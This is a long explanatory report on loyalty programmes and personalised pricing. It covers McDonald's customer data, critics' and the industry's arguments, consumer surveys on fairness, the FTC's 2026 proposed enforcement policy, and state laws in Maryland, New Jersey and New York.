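McDonald's active loyalty users had grown to nearly 220 million by August 2026 (Stone, 2026, *McDonald's Unifies Data from Nearly 220 Million Loyalty Users*). Kempczinski said the company was close to putting its major markets on one app, one loyalty programme and one "pricing engine". Sharing a pricing system between countries could make it easier to set prices for individuals, but it does not mean that McDonald's does so.

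McDonald's privacy policy allows the company to use customers' data to train AI models, but the accounts of the policy do not specify what kind. Forecasting visits and spending does not require a language model. The file also listed Rogers's habits under labels such as "On the Go Lunch in a Rush", which either a marketing team or a language model could have written.

### The hook, the hack and the hike

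Levine and Nguyen argue that loyalty programmes exploit their members in three stages, and they open with the example of McDonald's. In the first stage, which they call the hook, a company offers an attractive benefit for joining, such as 10% off today's purchase or a large number of airline miles. McDonald's brought back its Monopoly game in 2025, with a car among the prizes, and required players to join its loyalty programme.

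In the second stage, the hack, the company uses members' data to learn what makes them buy and how much they will pay. Levine and Nguyen cite privacy policies and consultants' advice to retailers as evidence. One firm recommends "decoy" options that make the intended choice look like a bargain. The software company Oracle suggests adding chance and using time limits to make members afraid of missing out.

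The third stage is the hike, in which the company raises fees or cuts benefits. Amazon Prime's yearly price rose from $79 in 2014 to $139 in 2025. Starbucks, Dunkin' and Chick-fil-A made points worth less, made rewards harder to reach or added conditions. Other companies moved benefits into more expensive tiers. Costco, for example, began opening early for members who pay for its higher tier. Members often stay anyway because they would lose their points by leaving or because the company makes it hard to cancel. The FTC alleged that cancelling an Uber subscription could take as many as 32 actions on 23 screens.

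Levine and Nguyen conclude that members can end up paying more than non-members, and that the most loyal may pay the most. Their examples of the third stage show that many programmes have become less generous, but not that profiling made this possible. A coffee chain that raises the number of points needed for a free drink does so for everyone and needs no data about individuals. Saved points can also keep members from leaving, whether or not the company has profiled them.

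The evidence that members pay more comes mainly from FTC complaints against Uber and Fleetcor, which sells fuel cards to businesses. The agency accused Fleetcor of charging hidden fees that cancelled out the promised savings, and in its complaint against Uber it quoted people who paid monthly fees without ever using the subscription. If the allegations are true, these customers lost money through fees, not because the companies used their data to set personal prices.

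Levine and Nguyen chose their examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is. They acknowledge that "many loyalty programs do deliver real rewards". When a KQED presenter asked Levine what McDonald's does with its members' data, he replied that "we don't really know" and called this part of the problem. His complaint is fair, because companies keep the evidence of how they use the data private. But that secrecy also means that critics are guessing when they describe this use.

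The loyalty industry replies that members make a fair exchange. *Your Loyalty File Isn't a Surveillance Dossier. It's a Relationship History*, published in the trade publication The Wise Marketer, points out that Fowler and Rogers chose to join, used the programmes for years and got something in return. It argues that a 515-page file reflects a long relationship and a strict disclosure law, and is no more proof of exploitation than a long bank statement. It adds that McDonald's, unlike Kroger, does not appear to sell its members' data.

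This is a good answer to anyone who treats the size of a file as evidence of harm, but a weaker one to the complaint about discounts. The Wise Marketer accepts that Fowler's discounts shrank as he bought more, and defends this loyalty penalty as good business on the grounds that a company doesn't always need to offer incentives to established customers.

Two loyalty specialists interviewed by Retail Dive said that companies do not give members fewer deals or higher prices, and neither would recommend treating loyal customers worse than others. Don Smith of the consultancy Brierley said that customers would leave a programme if they sensed that it was using their data to set prices. Mladen Vladic of the financial technology firm FIS said that a company has a business case for sending more promotions to a new member than to a frequent one if this brings a better return. He also thought that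 most customers spend little time analysing changes in their offers.

If Vladic is right about that, the threat of customers leaving protects them less than Smith suggests. Members can easily notice that a free drink now requires more points, because the company has to announce the change, but nobody tells them when a neighbour gets a better coupon.

The Wise Marketer concedes that companies tell customers very little when they sign up, though they disclose a great deal in response to a legal request. It recommends giving new members a short, plain summary of what data the company collects and why. This would help people decide whether to join, but it would not show them whether their offers were better or worse than anyone else's.

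## Surveys of what shoppers know and consider fair

Members can object to unequal offers only if they know that offers differ. Pollsters have asked members whether they know this, and what they think of personalised pricing after hearing it described. The description matters a great deal because many respondents seem to be learning of the practice for the first time.

### What shoppers know

In April 2026, Lake Research Partners held three online focus groups for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against personalised pricing. *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that some participants recognised dynamic pricing from flights, hotels and ride-hailing apps, but "virtually no one knew" of the personalised kind. Focus groups are too small to give percentages, but in a poll of 594 likely voters in Colorado that month, nearly three-quarters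 had heard little or nothing about surveillance pricing, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026). The poll may overstate ignorance, since people can know that shops vary their offers without knowing the campaigners' name for it.

In a 2005 US survey reported in Turow's *Open to Exploitation*, adults who used the internet tended to believe, wrongly, that stores could not charge them different prices based on what the stores knew about them.

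In *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) provide the most detailed European evidence, from two surveys of representative samples of Dutch adults in 2016. In April, they told 1,233 people that web shops can use data about a visitor to adjust prices, so two people might see different prices for the same product at the same time. About 57% said they had never experienced this, and 4% said they had often or very often. These answers don't measure how often it happened, because a shopper who sees only one price has nothing to compare it with.

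People know more about data collection. In a German survey by the research firm Eye Square, 69% said they knew that companies can analyse personal and shopping data through supermarket apps, and another 26% were partly aware of it, according to Particle.news' *Most Germans Use Supermarket Apps as Consumer Group Presses for Limits*. The Wise Marketer's *The Point of Loyalty releases 2026 For Love or Money Research* (2026) reports that 74% of people in a 2026 Australian loyalty industry study had heard of at least one of six uses of AI in loyalty programmes, up from 66% a year earlier. But a member may know that a supermarket uses past purchases to suggest a favourite yoghurt without knowing that it could use the same record to decide who pays full price for it.

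### Whether they consider it fair

In May 2024, Consumer Reports asked 2,022 US adults about online retailers charging different prices for the same goods depending on the buyer's personal information, as the privacy group EPIC describes the question in *Surveillance Pricing*. Of the respondents, 47% strongly opposed the practice, 19% somewhat opposed it, 7% supported it, and 26% had no preference.

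The same respondents were much less hostile to companies using AI or algorithms to decide which products to offer than to personal prices. About a third thought this at least somewhat good, a third at least somewhat bad, and a third were unsure. Yet steering customers towards particular products can also raise what they pay.

Dutch opinion was similar. More than 80% of the April 2016 sample considered it to some extent unacceptable and unfair for an online store to charge people different prices for the same product, and 72% leaned towards a ban. Fewer people object to prices that vary over time than to prices that vary between buyers. In Ipsos' US poll *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*, 78% thought every buyer should pay the same, while about 60% thought the price should stay the same over time.

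Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans in December 2025 and found that 62% were concerned about personalised pricing, but only 37% called it less fair than fixed pricing. Some people may worry about paying more without thinking the seller has done anything wrong.

Self-interest does not explain the pattern of opinion well either. Richer people can expect to pay more under personalised pricing, yet Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found them slightly more accepting of it and of dynamic pricing. On a scale from 15 to 105, people whose households had 3,000 euros more a month scored about 2 points higher. By comparison, women scored 5 points lower than men, and scores fell by about 3 points for every ten years of age.

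### The same difference as a discount

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius also asked the April sample about a web store that gives discounts based on people's online behaviour, such as the sites they have visited. About 65% found this unacceptable, compared with more than 80% for different prices. Responses were almost the same whether the respondent or someone else would get the discount. The 15-point gap may understate the effect of the word "discount", because only the discount question mentioned browsing history, and many people dislike the use of that data in itself.

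In a November 2016 survey, 1,202 Dutch adults rated fifteen pricing practices on a seven-point scale. Each score below is the percentage who chose one of the top two points minus the percentage who chose one of the bottom two.

| Practice | Net score |
|---|---|
| Supermarket gives a discount to loyalty card holders | +32 |
| Students get a discount | +27 |
| Discount for buying five bottles of soda | +17 |
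| DVD costs more in the Netherlands than in Kenya | −4 |
| Market trader asks less from people who look poor | −22 |
| Holiday cottages cost more in school holidays | −25 |
| Airline raises the price when seats are almost sold out | −56 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more and others less | −75 |

Discounts scored better on average than surcharges. The researchers suggest that missing a discount feels less like a loss than paying a premium does, and that people resent prices they can't avoid. Almost anyone can get a loyalty card, but parents of schoolchildren can't easily take holidays in term time. Neither explanation covers every case. The market trader's lower price scored −22, which counts against the argument that personalised discounts are fair because they help the poor.

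The loyalty card's score also supports reward targeting less than it seems to, because the question described a discount for card holders without mentioning that some of them might get a better one than others.

Two US surveys by Consumer Reports show how much wording can matter. In September 2025, 72% of 386 recent Instacart users said the company should not charge customers different prices for any reason, and only 14% accepted differences based on purchase history (Consumer Reports, 2025). Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) asked 2,183 adults in April 2026 about ride-hailing companies that offer "varying discounts for similar trips". Only 18% said companies should not do this for any reason, and 52% accepted discounts based on habits, such as how often someone uses the service.

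The service and the sample differed too, so the word "discount" cannot account for the whole gap. The word also did not make every practice acceptable, since only 9% approved of discounts that depend on facts such as a customer's gender, income or phone. Respondents who approved of discounts based on how often someone rides may have been thinking of a reward for regular riders. The researchers at Lyft recommended nearly the opposite, moving coupons from frequent riders to new and lapsed ones.

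Two New Jersey polls in April 2026 produced opposite majorities. The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union of grocery workers, commissioned a survey of 600 registered voters on 13–17 April. GBAO's *New Jersey Voters Say No To Digital Price Tags & Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that 65% supported a ban on both technologies and 29% opposed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, commissioned the other poll from Morning Consult. Food Trade News' *NJ Debates Algorithmic Price Laws* (2026) reports that 70% of residents opposed a ban on algorithm-based tools such as loyalty programmes, personalised coupons and discounts for seniors and students.

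Each client had bundled personalised pricing with something that made its own position more attractive. The union added digital price tags, which 61% of voters expected to raise their bills. The industry group added student and senior discounts, which are popular and require no profiling. A voter could consistently want to ban personal surcharges and keep personal coupons, although the two can lead to the same prices.

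Polls also gave conflicting results when they asked about giving up discounts. In the Morning Consult poll, 69% preferred keeping access to discounts over uniform prices for all. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports that in a national poll the next month, 72% of voters would accept smaller discounts on average if every customer were offered the same price. New Jersey may differ from the rest of the country, but it is more likely that many people have no settled view and respond to whichever loss the question brings to mind.

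### More tolerance for an algorithm

People also judge a price difference by who or what they think set it. Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024), in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, ran four experiments with 276 to 469 participants each, recruited through online platforms. In one, more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance and coming across an article that revealed that the insurer's prices varied with age, gender and socioeconomic status. The researchers told some that a sales manager set the prices and others that an automated algorithm did. Those in the algorithm group rated the prices as fairer and were more willing to buy.

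The proposed reason is that people feel less judged, and therefore less exploited, by software than by a person. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, Barasch explains that shoppers see the price as "just math, not personal". Columbia Business School reports that, in a further experiment, the preference for algorithms shrank when prices varied with time instead of with the customer's traits. This supports the explanation, because time-based prices give customers no reason to feel judged. The preference also weakened when the different prices were meant to benefit a community or cause, perhaps because participants had less reason to suspect a manager with good intentions.

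These results show that people object less to an algorithm than to a manager, not that they approve of either. The purchases were imaginary, and a real customer with money at stake may be harder to placate. In 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. By his account, a customer service agent told them "it's just the algorithm", which did not stop him from making the complaint public. (New York's financial regulator later found that the bank behind the card had not discriminated by sex.)

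People who feel less judged by an algorithm can still face bias from it, as the racial gaps in the mortgage tests show. The experiments did not involve a chatbot. If people tolerate algorithms because they seem impersonal, they may be less forgiving of a shopping assistant that talks like a person, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why people join anyway

Disapproval has not kept people out of loyalty programmes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, commissioned a survey in July and August 2024 that drew 2,719 responses from a randomly selected panel. The CMA's *Appendix A* reports that 97% of grocery shoppers belonged to at least one supermarket scheme and that the average shopper belonged to three. In Australia, 93% of consumers belong to at least one programme, according to The Wise Marketer's *For Love or Money 2026 Tells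 the Story of Customer Loyalty* (2026).

Yet 43% of British shoppers considered it unfair that members pay less than non-members for some products, as the CMA's *Executive summary* notes. With 97% enrolled, at least 40% of shoppers must belong to a scheme while thinking its prices unfair. (The share was far higher, about four in five, when the consumer group CHOICE asked over 8,000 of its own supporters in Australia, for *Supermarket loyalty programs not a fair price to pay*, but people who support a consumer group are hardly typical shoppers.)

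One reading is that people accept the trade. In the British survey, 69% thought member prices offered good savings, and the CMA's check found average savings of 17% to 25% on the products concerned. Only 7% had stayed out of a scheme because of worries about their data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Members also seem to enjoy the programmes. When the consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 1,400 consumers in November 2025, 66% said loyalty programmes made them feel excited about rewards or offers, and 4% said they felt frustrated or disappointed.

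Alternatively, members may not know what they have agreed to. The radio station 6PR reported that in a 2021 CHOICE survey of over 1,000 Australians, 90% had joined a programme but only 25% had read the privacy agreement. Groundwork Collaborative found that support for loyalty programmes fell sharply once pollsters explained how the programmes use personal data. Its announcement gives no sample size, and because the group wants a ban, the explanation may not have been neutral. Still, people who already understood and accepted these uses of their data should not change their minds much when they hear them described.

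Shoppers' ignorance cannot explain the British result, because the supermarkets advertise both prices. It is a better explanation for personal coupons, since members cannot see what other members receive.

Shoppers may also join loyalty programmes because staying out puts them at a disadvantage. The German consumer federation vzbv points out that app discounts exclude people who have no smartphone or do not want to share their data, while printed leaflets are becoming rarer. In Britain, 55% of shoppers suspected that supermarkets inflate the non-member price during loyalty promotions. Someone who believes this may join to avoid the inflated price rather than because they think discounts are a good exchange for their data.

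### Opinion, harm and expectation

A practice can be unpopular and still save most people money. In the simulated US supermarket, personalised prices left 84% of customers better off, but many of them would probably have told a pollster that such prices were unfair. They would not be confused, because a person can object to a rule that benefits them. A popular practice can also harm customers. The loyalty card was the most acceptable practice in the Dutch survey, but a retailer can use one to impose a loyalty penalty that members never notice.

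Surveys are also a poor guide to what customers will do. In the Talker Research survey, 66% said they would stop shopping with a retailer that charged them more because of their personal data or purchase history. Of the British shoppers, 43% thought member prices were unfair, but 76% said these prices had not affected where they shopped.

Beliefs about prices matter where a legal test depends on what consumers expect, as it does in the FTC's proposed policy on personalised pricing. Few of these polls measured expectations, though. The finding that 78% of Americans think every buyer should pay the same doesn't show whether they believe every buyer does. To find out, pollsters would have to show people a price in a shopping app and ask whether another customer would see the same one.

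## Law and enforcement in the United States

No federal statute specifically covers personalised prices in shops, so the Federal Trade Commission relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its case against secret personalised prices starts with whether shoppers expect everyone to pay the same price. Several states have passed their own laws, usually with an exception for loyalty programmes.

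### The FTC's inquiry

In July 2024 the FTC voted 5–0 to demand information from eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and the consultancy McKinsey. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the eight as "intermediaries" because they supply pricing tools, data or advice to other businesses. The inquiry could therefore show what retailers could buy, but not directly what any retailer charged.

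FTC staff published their first findings on pricing firms in January 2025. The firms had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops, and their tools could use data as detailed as a customer's mouse movements. Some clients may still charge every customer the same price, so the figure of 250 is not a count of sellers that personalise prices.

The best-known cases in the findings, which involve a pharmacy, a betting site and baby thermometers, are hypothetical. FTC staff invented them because the agency may publish companies' confidential material only in aggregated or anonymous form. They illustrate what the tools make possible but are not evidence that any company has used them in these ways. In August 2026 the FTC still described the effects of personalised pricing on consumers as "unclear".

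### The argument from expectations

On 19 August 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, which explains how the agency would apply existing law. The FTC argues that retailers will probably break the law if customers have reason to expect uniform prices and are not told that prices are personalised. It accepts that Congress has not given it power to prohibit personalised pricing "in all circumstances".

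A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if the point matters to the consumer's decision. Leaving something out can be as deceptive as a false claim. The FTC argues that people who look at a shelf or a product page reasonably expect the price to be the same for anyone else shopping there at that moment, so a retailer that personalises it and keeps quiet misleads them. The omission matters because a customer who knew could go to another shop, use private browsing or decide not to buy. (Private browsing would do little for loyalty programme members, who have to identify themselves to get their discounts.)

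The argument for a duty to tell shoppers about personalised prices depends on their expecting everyone to pay the same. It does not apply to insurance or credit, where people expect the price to depend on their own circumstances, and the evidence that they expect uniform prices in shops is weak. The FTC cites a survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, but this does not show what they expect about prices. The Colorado poll, which found that few voters knew much about surveillance pricing, is more relevant but still indirect. If personalised prices became common and well known, shoppers could no longer reasonably assume that everyone pays the same, so the duty to tell them would weaken as the practice spread.

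### Unfairness and privacy

The FTC also argues that secret personalised prices can be unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. In one of the agency's scenarios, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show several children in the household. If the family pays $4.50 and other customers pay $4, the injury is the extra 50 cents, which the family can hardly avoid without knowing about it.

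The chain might answer that higher prices for some customers pay for lower prices for others. The FTC replies that a retailer can provide any such benefit without hiding what it does, so the benefit does not justify the secrecy. With this argument, the agency does not have to prove that personalised prices harm consumers overall. But telling customers could end some personalised pricing, along with the discounts it pays for. In Acquisti and Varian's model, a seller gains nothing from tracking purchases once every customer understands the scheme and plans ahead.

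The FTC also writes that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. The evidence is more mixed, since Dubé and Misra, whom the agency cites, found that consumers' losses at ZipRecruiter did not rise steadily with the amount of data the company used.

A third argument concerns the data rather than the price. According to the FTC, a business may break the law if it collects or uses personal data for personalised pricing without adequate disclosure or consent. It may also be liable for using data gathered by someone else, such as income estimates that a supermarket buys from a data broker, if it does not check that people agreed to the collection for that purpose. The agency has used Section 5 this way before, for example in 2017, when it accused the television maker Vizio of recording what people watched without their consent.

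The agency takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the retailer discloses them fully.

### Three things to disclose

The FTC wants retailers to tell customers that a price is personalised, on what basis they set it, and what types of data they used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The agency would probably accept a notice that the price reflects the retailer's estimate of what the customer is willing to pay, based on the customer's earlier purchases through the same account. It compares such notices with those that lenders must give when they offer worse terms because of a credit report. A borrower can then find and dispute an error in the report. A similar notice might have helped the Kroger member whose profile understated his income, if Kroger had used that figure to choose his discounts.

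It is unclear how the FTC's proposed policy statement would apply to loyalty discounts. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, reads the proposal as covering individual discounts, coupons and loyalty incentives. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) likewise advises companies with loyalty programmes to review their practices. Yet in all seven of the FTC's scenarios the customer pays a higher price, and none involves a retailer that withholds a coupon. The scenarios include a hotel that charges more to someone travelling to a funeral and a taxi app that charges more to someone with no rival app on their phone.

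If a shop lists an item at 5 dollars and sends half its members a 1-dollar coupon, it can easily print a notice on the coupon, but only the members who pay less would see it. To inform the others, the shop would need to add a notice to the ordinary price tag. The FTC does not discuss whether the shop is required to do so.

### Reactions to the proposal

Consumer groups mostly consider disclosure too weak a remedy. In *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the director of the American Economic Liberties Project calls the proposal "two years too late and not nearly enough". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports found it "encouraging" but objected to leaving consumers to read detailed notices. EPIC and other groups urged the agency to treat the practice itself as unfair, which the proposal had left open.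 Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) makes a similar case in its title. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for limits on how businesses use personal data and more consumer control over its use in pricing.

*Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticises the proposal from the other side, objecting to "one-size-fits-all guidance". It still prefers the proposal to the binding federal rule that the FTC had suggested earlier in the year, which it considers close to or beyond the limits of the agency's powers.

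The FTC extended the comment period to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). It does not appear to have issued a final statement by early December 2026. The lack of a final statement matters less than the lack of a final regulation would, because even a final statement would not bind the agency or the public. The FTC can already bring a case under Section 5, and it would have to prove that the company broke an existing law whether or not the statement is finalised.

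In December 2025, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle an FTC lawsuit over its advertising and subscription practices. The lawsuit did not concern Instacart's price tests, which the company ended a few days after the settlement.

### State laws in December 2026

New York acted first, with a disclosure law that took effect in 2025. When an algorithm uses personal data to set a price, the seller must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and the law survived a court challenge by the National Retail Federation. The required sentence omits the basis for the price and the type of data used, both of which the FTC wants disclosed. Customers also can't tell from it whether they are paying more or less than other people.

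Other states have gone further and banned some personalised prices. The table compares two enacted state laws with a New York State bill and a New York City measure.

| | Maryland | New Jersey | New York State | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 October 2026 | Takes effect 1 August 2027 | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor | Approved by the council in November 2026 |
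| Scope | Tax-exempt food from large food shops and delivery services | Groceries and related household necessities | Most goods and services, with exceptions such as insurance and banking | Goods and services sold in the city |
| What it bans | Using personal data to set a higher price | Using personal data to vary the price | Using personal data in an algorithm to set different prices | Using personal data to offer different prices |
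| Loyalty discounts | Allowed | Allowed if all members get uniform benefits | Allowed in opt-in programmes, including discounts based on past purchases | Exempt in the bill as introduced |

Maryland's law applies only to shops of at least 15,000 square feet, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState, and only to food that is exempt from sales tax, so a supermarket could still personalise the price of shampoo. Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) notes an exception for customers who consent. How well the law protects shoppers may depend on what counts as consent, because a retailer could try to obtain it in the terms people accept when they join a loyalty programme.

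New Jersey's legislators narrowed their bill banning surveillance pricing from goods and services in general to groceries and household necessities, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026). The law also stops shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027 while the state studies them. The attorney general can enforce the ban under the state's consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for each later one. New Jersey is also the first state to let customers themselves sue over surveillance pricing, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

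The New York State bill has the widest scope of the three state bans. It defines personal data as any data that identifies a particular consumer or device, or could reasonably be linked to one directly or indirectly, except for some location data that customers knowingly share. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), this includes purchase history and inferences such as household size. Covering inferences matters because they make up most of what a language model adds to a customer's profile.

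Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and there appears to be no report that she has done either. New York governors often negotiate changes before signing, and the law firm Clark Hill (2026) considered changes to this bill likely. In *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project asks Hochul to restore customers' right to sue, which legislators had removed, and to reject exceptions for particular industries.

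The city council acted without waiting for her, and its measure makes New York the second US city with such a ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, the bill as introduced covered the use of a shopper's location, movements, browsing history, biometric information and purchase history.

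Connecticut has also enacted a ban, and IAPP counts 24 states that have proposed similar measures. In August 2026, a California legislator was still trying to get a bill to the governor (CBS News, *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*). California's attorney general is examining how the state's existing privacy law applies to such pricing.

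These laws use the term "dynamic pricing" to mean different things. Maryland bans "dynamic pricing", which it defines as setting prices based on personal data. The New York State bill would let companies continue the practice, but it applies the term to prices that don't depend on personal data. DLA Piper warns that such differences could make it hard for a national retailer to follow one policy everywhere.

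### What the loyalty exemption allows

Suppose a supermarket wants 60 of its 100 loyalty members to pay $4 for a box of cereal and the other 40, who would buy it anyway, to pay $5. It could list the cereal at $4 and charge the 40 members a dollar more, or list it at $5 and send the 60 members a $1 coupon. Each member pays the same price under either scheme, but the laws appear to treat the schemes differently.

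| | List at $4 and charge 40 members $1 more | List at $5 and send 60 members a $1 coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Banned, unless the members consent or another exception applies | Allowed |
| New Jersey | Banned | Banned, because members get unequal benefits |
| New York State bill | Banned | Allowed, if members have opted in and the coupons depend on past purchases |

Critics of the exemption say it makes a ban on higher prices easy to avoid, because a retailer can raise the list price for everyone and then give most customers some of the money back. The argument holds for the prices in the example, but the method has limits. Non-members and visitors also pay the list price, so a shop that raises it too far will lose them to competitors. And if hardly anyone pays the list price, calling it the "regular" price may be deceptive. The FTC cites a 1965 decision in which the Supreme Court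 noted that it had "long been considered a deceptive practice" to advertise a special price by falsely claiming that the product usually costs more.

New Jersey's exemption is stricter than the others. According to Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, a loyalty discount is "bona fide" only if members join voluntarily, all members receive uniform price benefits under uniform and publicly available terms, and the programme discloses those benefits clearly. A supermarket could therefore charge all members $4 and everyone else $5, but could not use a model to choose which members get the lower price.

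The meaning of "uniform" is still open to argument. A programme might publish a rule that any member who has not shopped for 30 days gets 5 dollars off. The rule applies to everyone, and a regular customer could qualify by staying away for a month, but on any given day only some members would have the discount. A term such as "we choose offers to suit each member" also applies to everyone, but the resulting discounts could hardly be called uniform. In *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action*, EPIC asks legislators to narrow the loyalty exemption and clarify key definitions. Consumer Reports recommends in *New Jersey becomes third state to curb personalized pricing* that programmes publish their discounts and the conditions for receiving them. Members could then see a loyalty penalty, even where the law allowed it.

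The New York State bill would leave the loyalty penalty largely untouched. It protects loyalty programme discounts based on past purchases, according to WAMC's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). That includes coupons sent only to members who have stopped buying, as well as rewards for frequent shoppers. The state senate's majority leader told WAMC that legislators were "not trying to capture loyalty programs and legitimate discounts". Many of them may have been thinking of programmes that reward frequent shoppers, rather than ones that reserve their best offers for members who buy little.

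### Would bans end discounts?

Business groups reply that strict rules would cost shoppers money. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, warned that the state's law could end some loyalty programmes, coupons and customer-specific discounts. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told New York's city council that its bill would cover "everyday personalized discounting practices" that make groceries more affordable. Partnership for New York City, a business group, predicts in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that companies facing different city and state rules would drop all pricing programmes that use customer data rather than risk breaking either set.

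The groups are probably right that some targeted coupons would disappear. New Jersey's law seems intended to have that effect on groceries, and the 60 members in the example would notice the loss. But the groups leave out the price that would replace the coupons. If the supermarket had to charge every member the same, it might choose 5 dollars, which would leave the 60 worse off and benefit nobody, or 4 dollars, which would save the other 40 money and leave nobody worse off. Its choice would depend on how many of the 60 would stop buying at 5. If the cereal costs the supermarket 3 dollars and none of the 60 would pay 5, it would earn 100 dollars by charging 4 and only 80 by charging 5, so it would lower the price.

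It is too early to tell how these laws affect what customers pay. Maryland's had been in force for only two months by December 2026, and it allows the discounts in question. New Jersey's ban will provide a better test after August 2027. Researchers could compare what a supermarket chain's customers pay after coupons in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania, before and after the ban. Counting coupons would not be enough, because customers could pay more or less overall when the chain issues fewer of them.

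### "Bona fide" programmes in privacy law

Privacy laws also use the phrase "bona fide loyalty program", but for a different purpose. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021, for example, lets people refuse certain uses of their data and forbids companies from charging them more for refusing. Without an exception, a supermarket might have to give the member discount to someone who refused to let it use their purchase records. The law therefore allows price differences related to a customer's voluntary participation in a bona fide loyalty, rewards, discount or club card programme. Many other states have copied this exception.

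In California, a company may offer a discount in return for personal data only if the discount is reasonably related to the data's value to the business. It must also explain the exchange to customers and get their agreement.

These provisions deal with differences in treatment between people who share their data and people who refuse. They were not written for unequal offers between members, and they do little to help someone who joined a programme voluntarily find out why another member has a better coupon. Customers' rights to see and delete their records are more useful for that, as seen in the files that Kroger, Starbucks and McDonald's had to release.

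### Lawsuits by customers

Customers have also begun to sue. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), by the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes "a growing wave of class actions" over the use of consumer data to set or adjust prices. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes losses of a few cents or dollars each worth taking to court.

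To show that they lost money, plaintiffs in such cases need to know what they would have paid otherwise. Like journalists, they cannot learn this from a member's own file, which does not contain other people's prices. If an uplift model denied someone a coupon, the retailer can say that the customer paid the listed price. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which a journalist cannot do. A case that gets that far could reveal how a loyalty programme chooses its discounts, regardless of who wins.

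### Civil-rights law

Federal civil-rights law covers some discrimination in retail discounts but leaves large gaps. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, which include grocery purchases. A shop that gave Black members smaller discounts because of their race would violate the act. A plaintiff has to prove that the discrimination was intentional and that they would have been treated better but for their race. The act does not cover discrimination based on sex or age.

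In restaurants, hotels and places of entertainment, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin, but not by sex. It would apply to the rewards that McDonald's offers in its restaurants, but it does not cover most shops.

Some state laws go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of every kind and many more traits. In 1985 the state's supreme court ruled that car washes and nightclubs had violated the act by giving women discounts. The court rejected the defence that men merely paid the normal price. That reasoning fits loyalty coupons well, since it treats a discount for one group as worse treatment of the other.

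Besides its ban on higher food prices, Maryland's new law restricts the use of "protected class data" in offering, advertising or selling goods and services, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). This restriction may be the clearest rule so far against direct discrimination in personalised offers.

The Civil Rights Act of 1866 is much harder to apply when a retailer uses a proxy for race. A retailer that sends coupons to everyone who lives near a rival shop has not used anyone's race, even if one racial group gets much larger discounts on average. A claim under the act would fail unless the retailer chose the rule because of race. Language models make it harder to tell whether race was used, because a model might infer a customer's ethnicity from their shopping and base an offer partly on it without stating the inference. The plaintiff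 would then have to prove intentional discrimination even though nobody at the company had intended it.

### Rules for language models

Neither the FTC's proposal nor any of the state rules described here appears to name language models. DLA Piper reports that Maryland's law is aimed partly at AI systems that process data from loyalty programmes. But the bans depend on what a company does with personal data rather than on which software it uses, so a retailer could not avoid them by replacing its statistical model with a language model.

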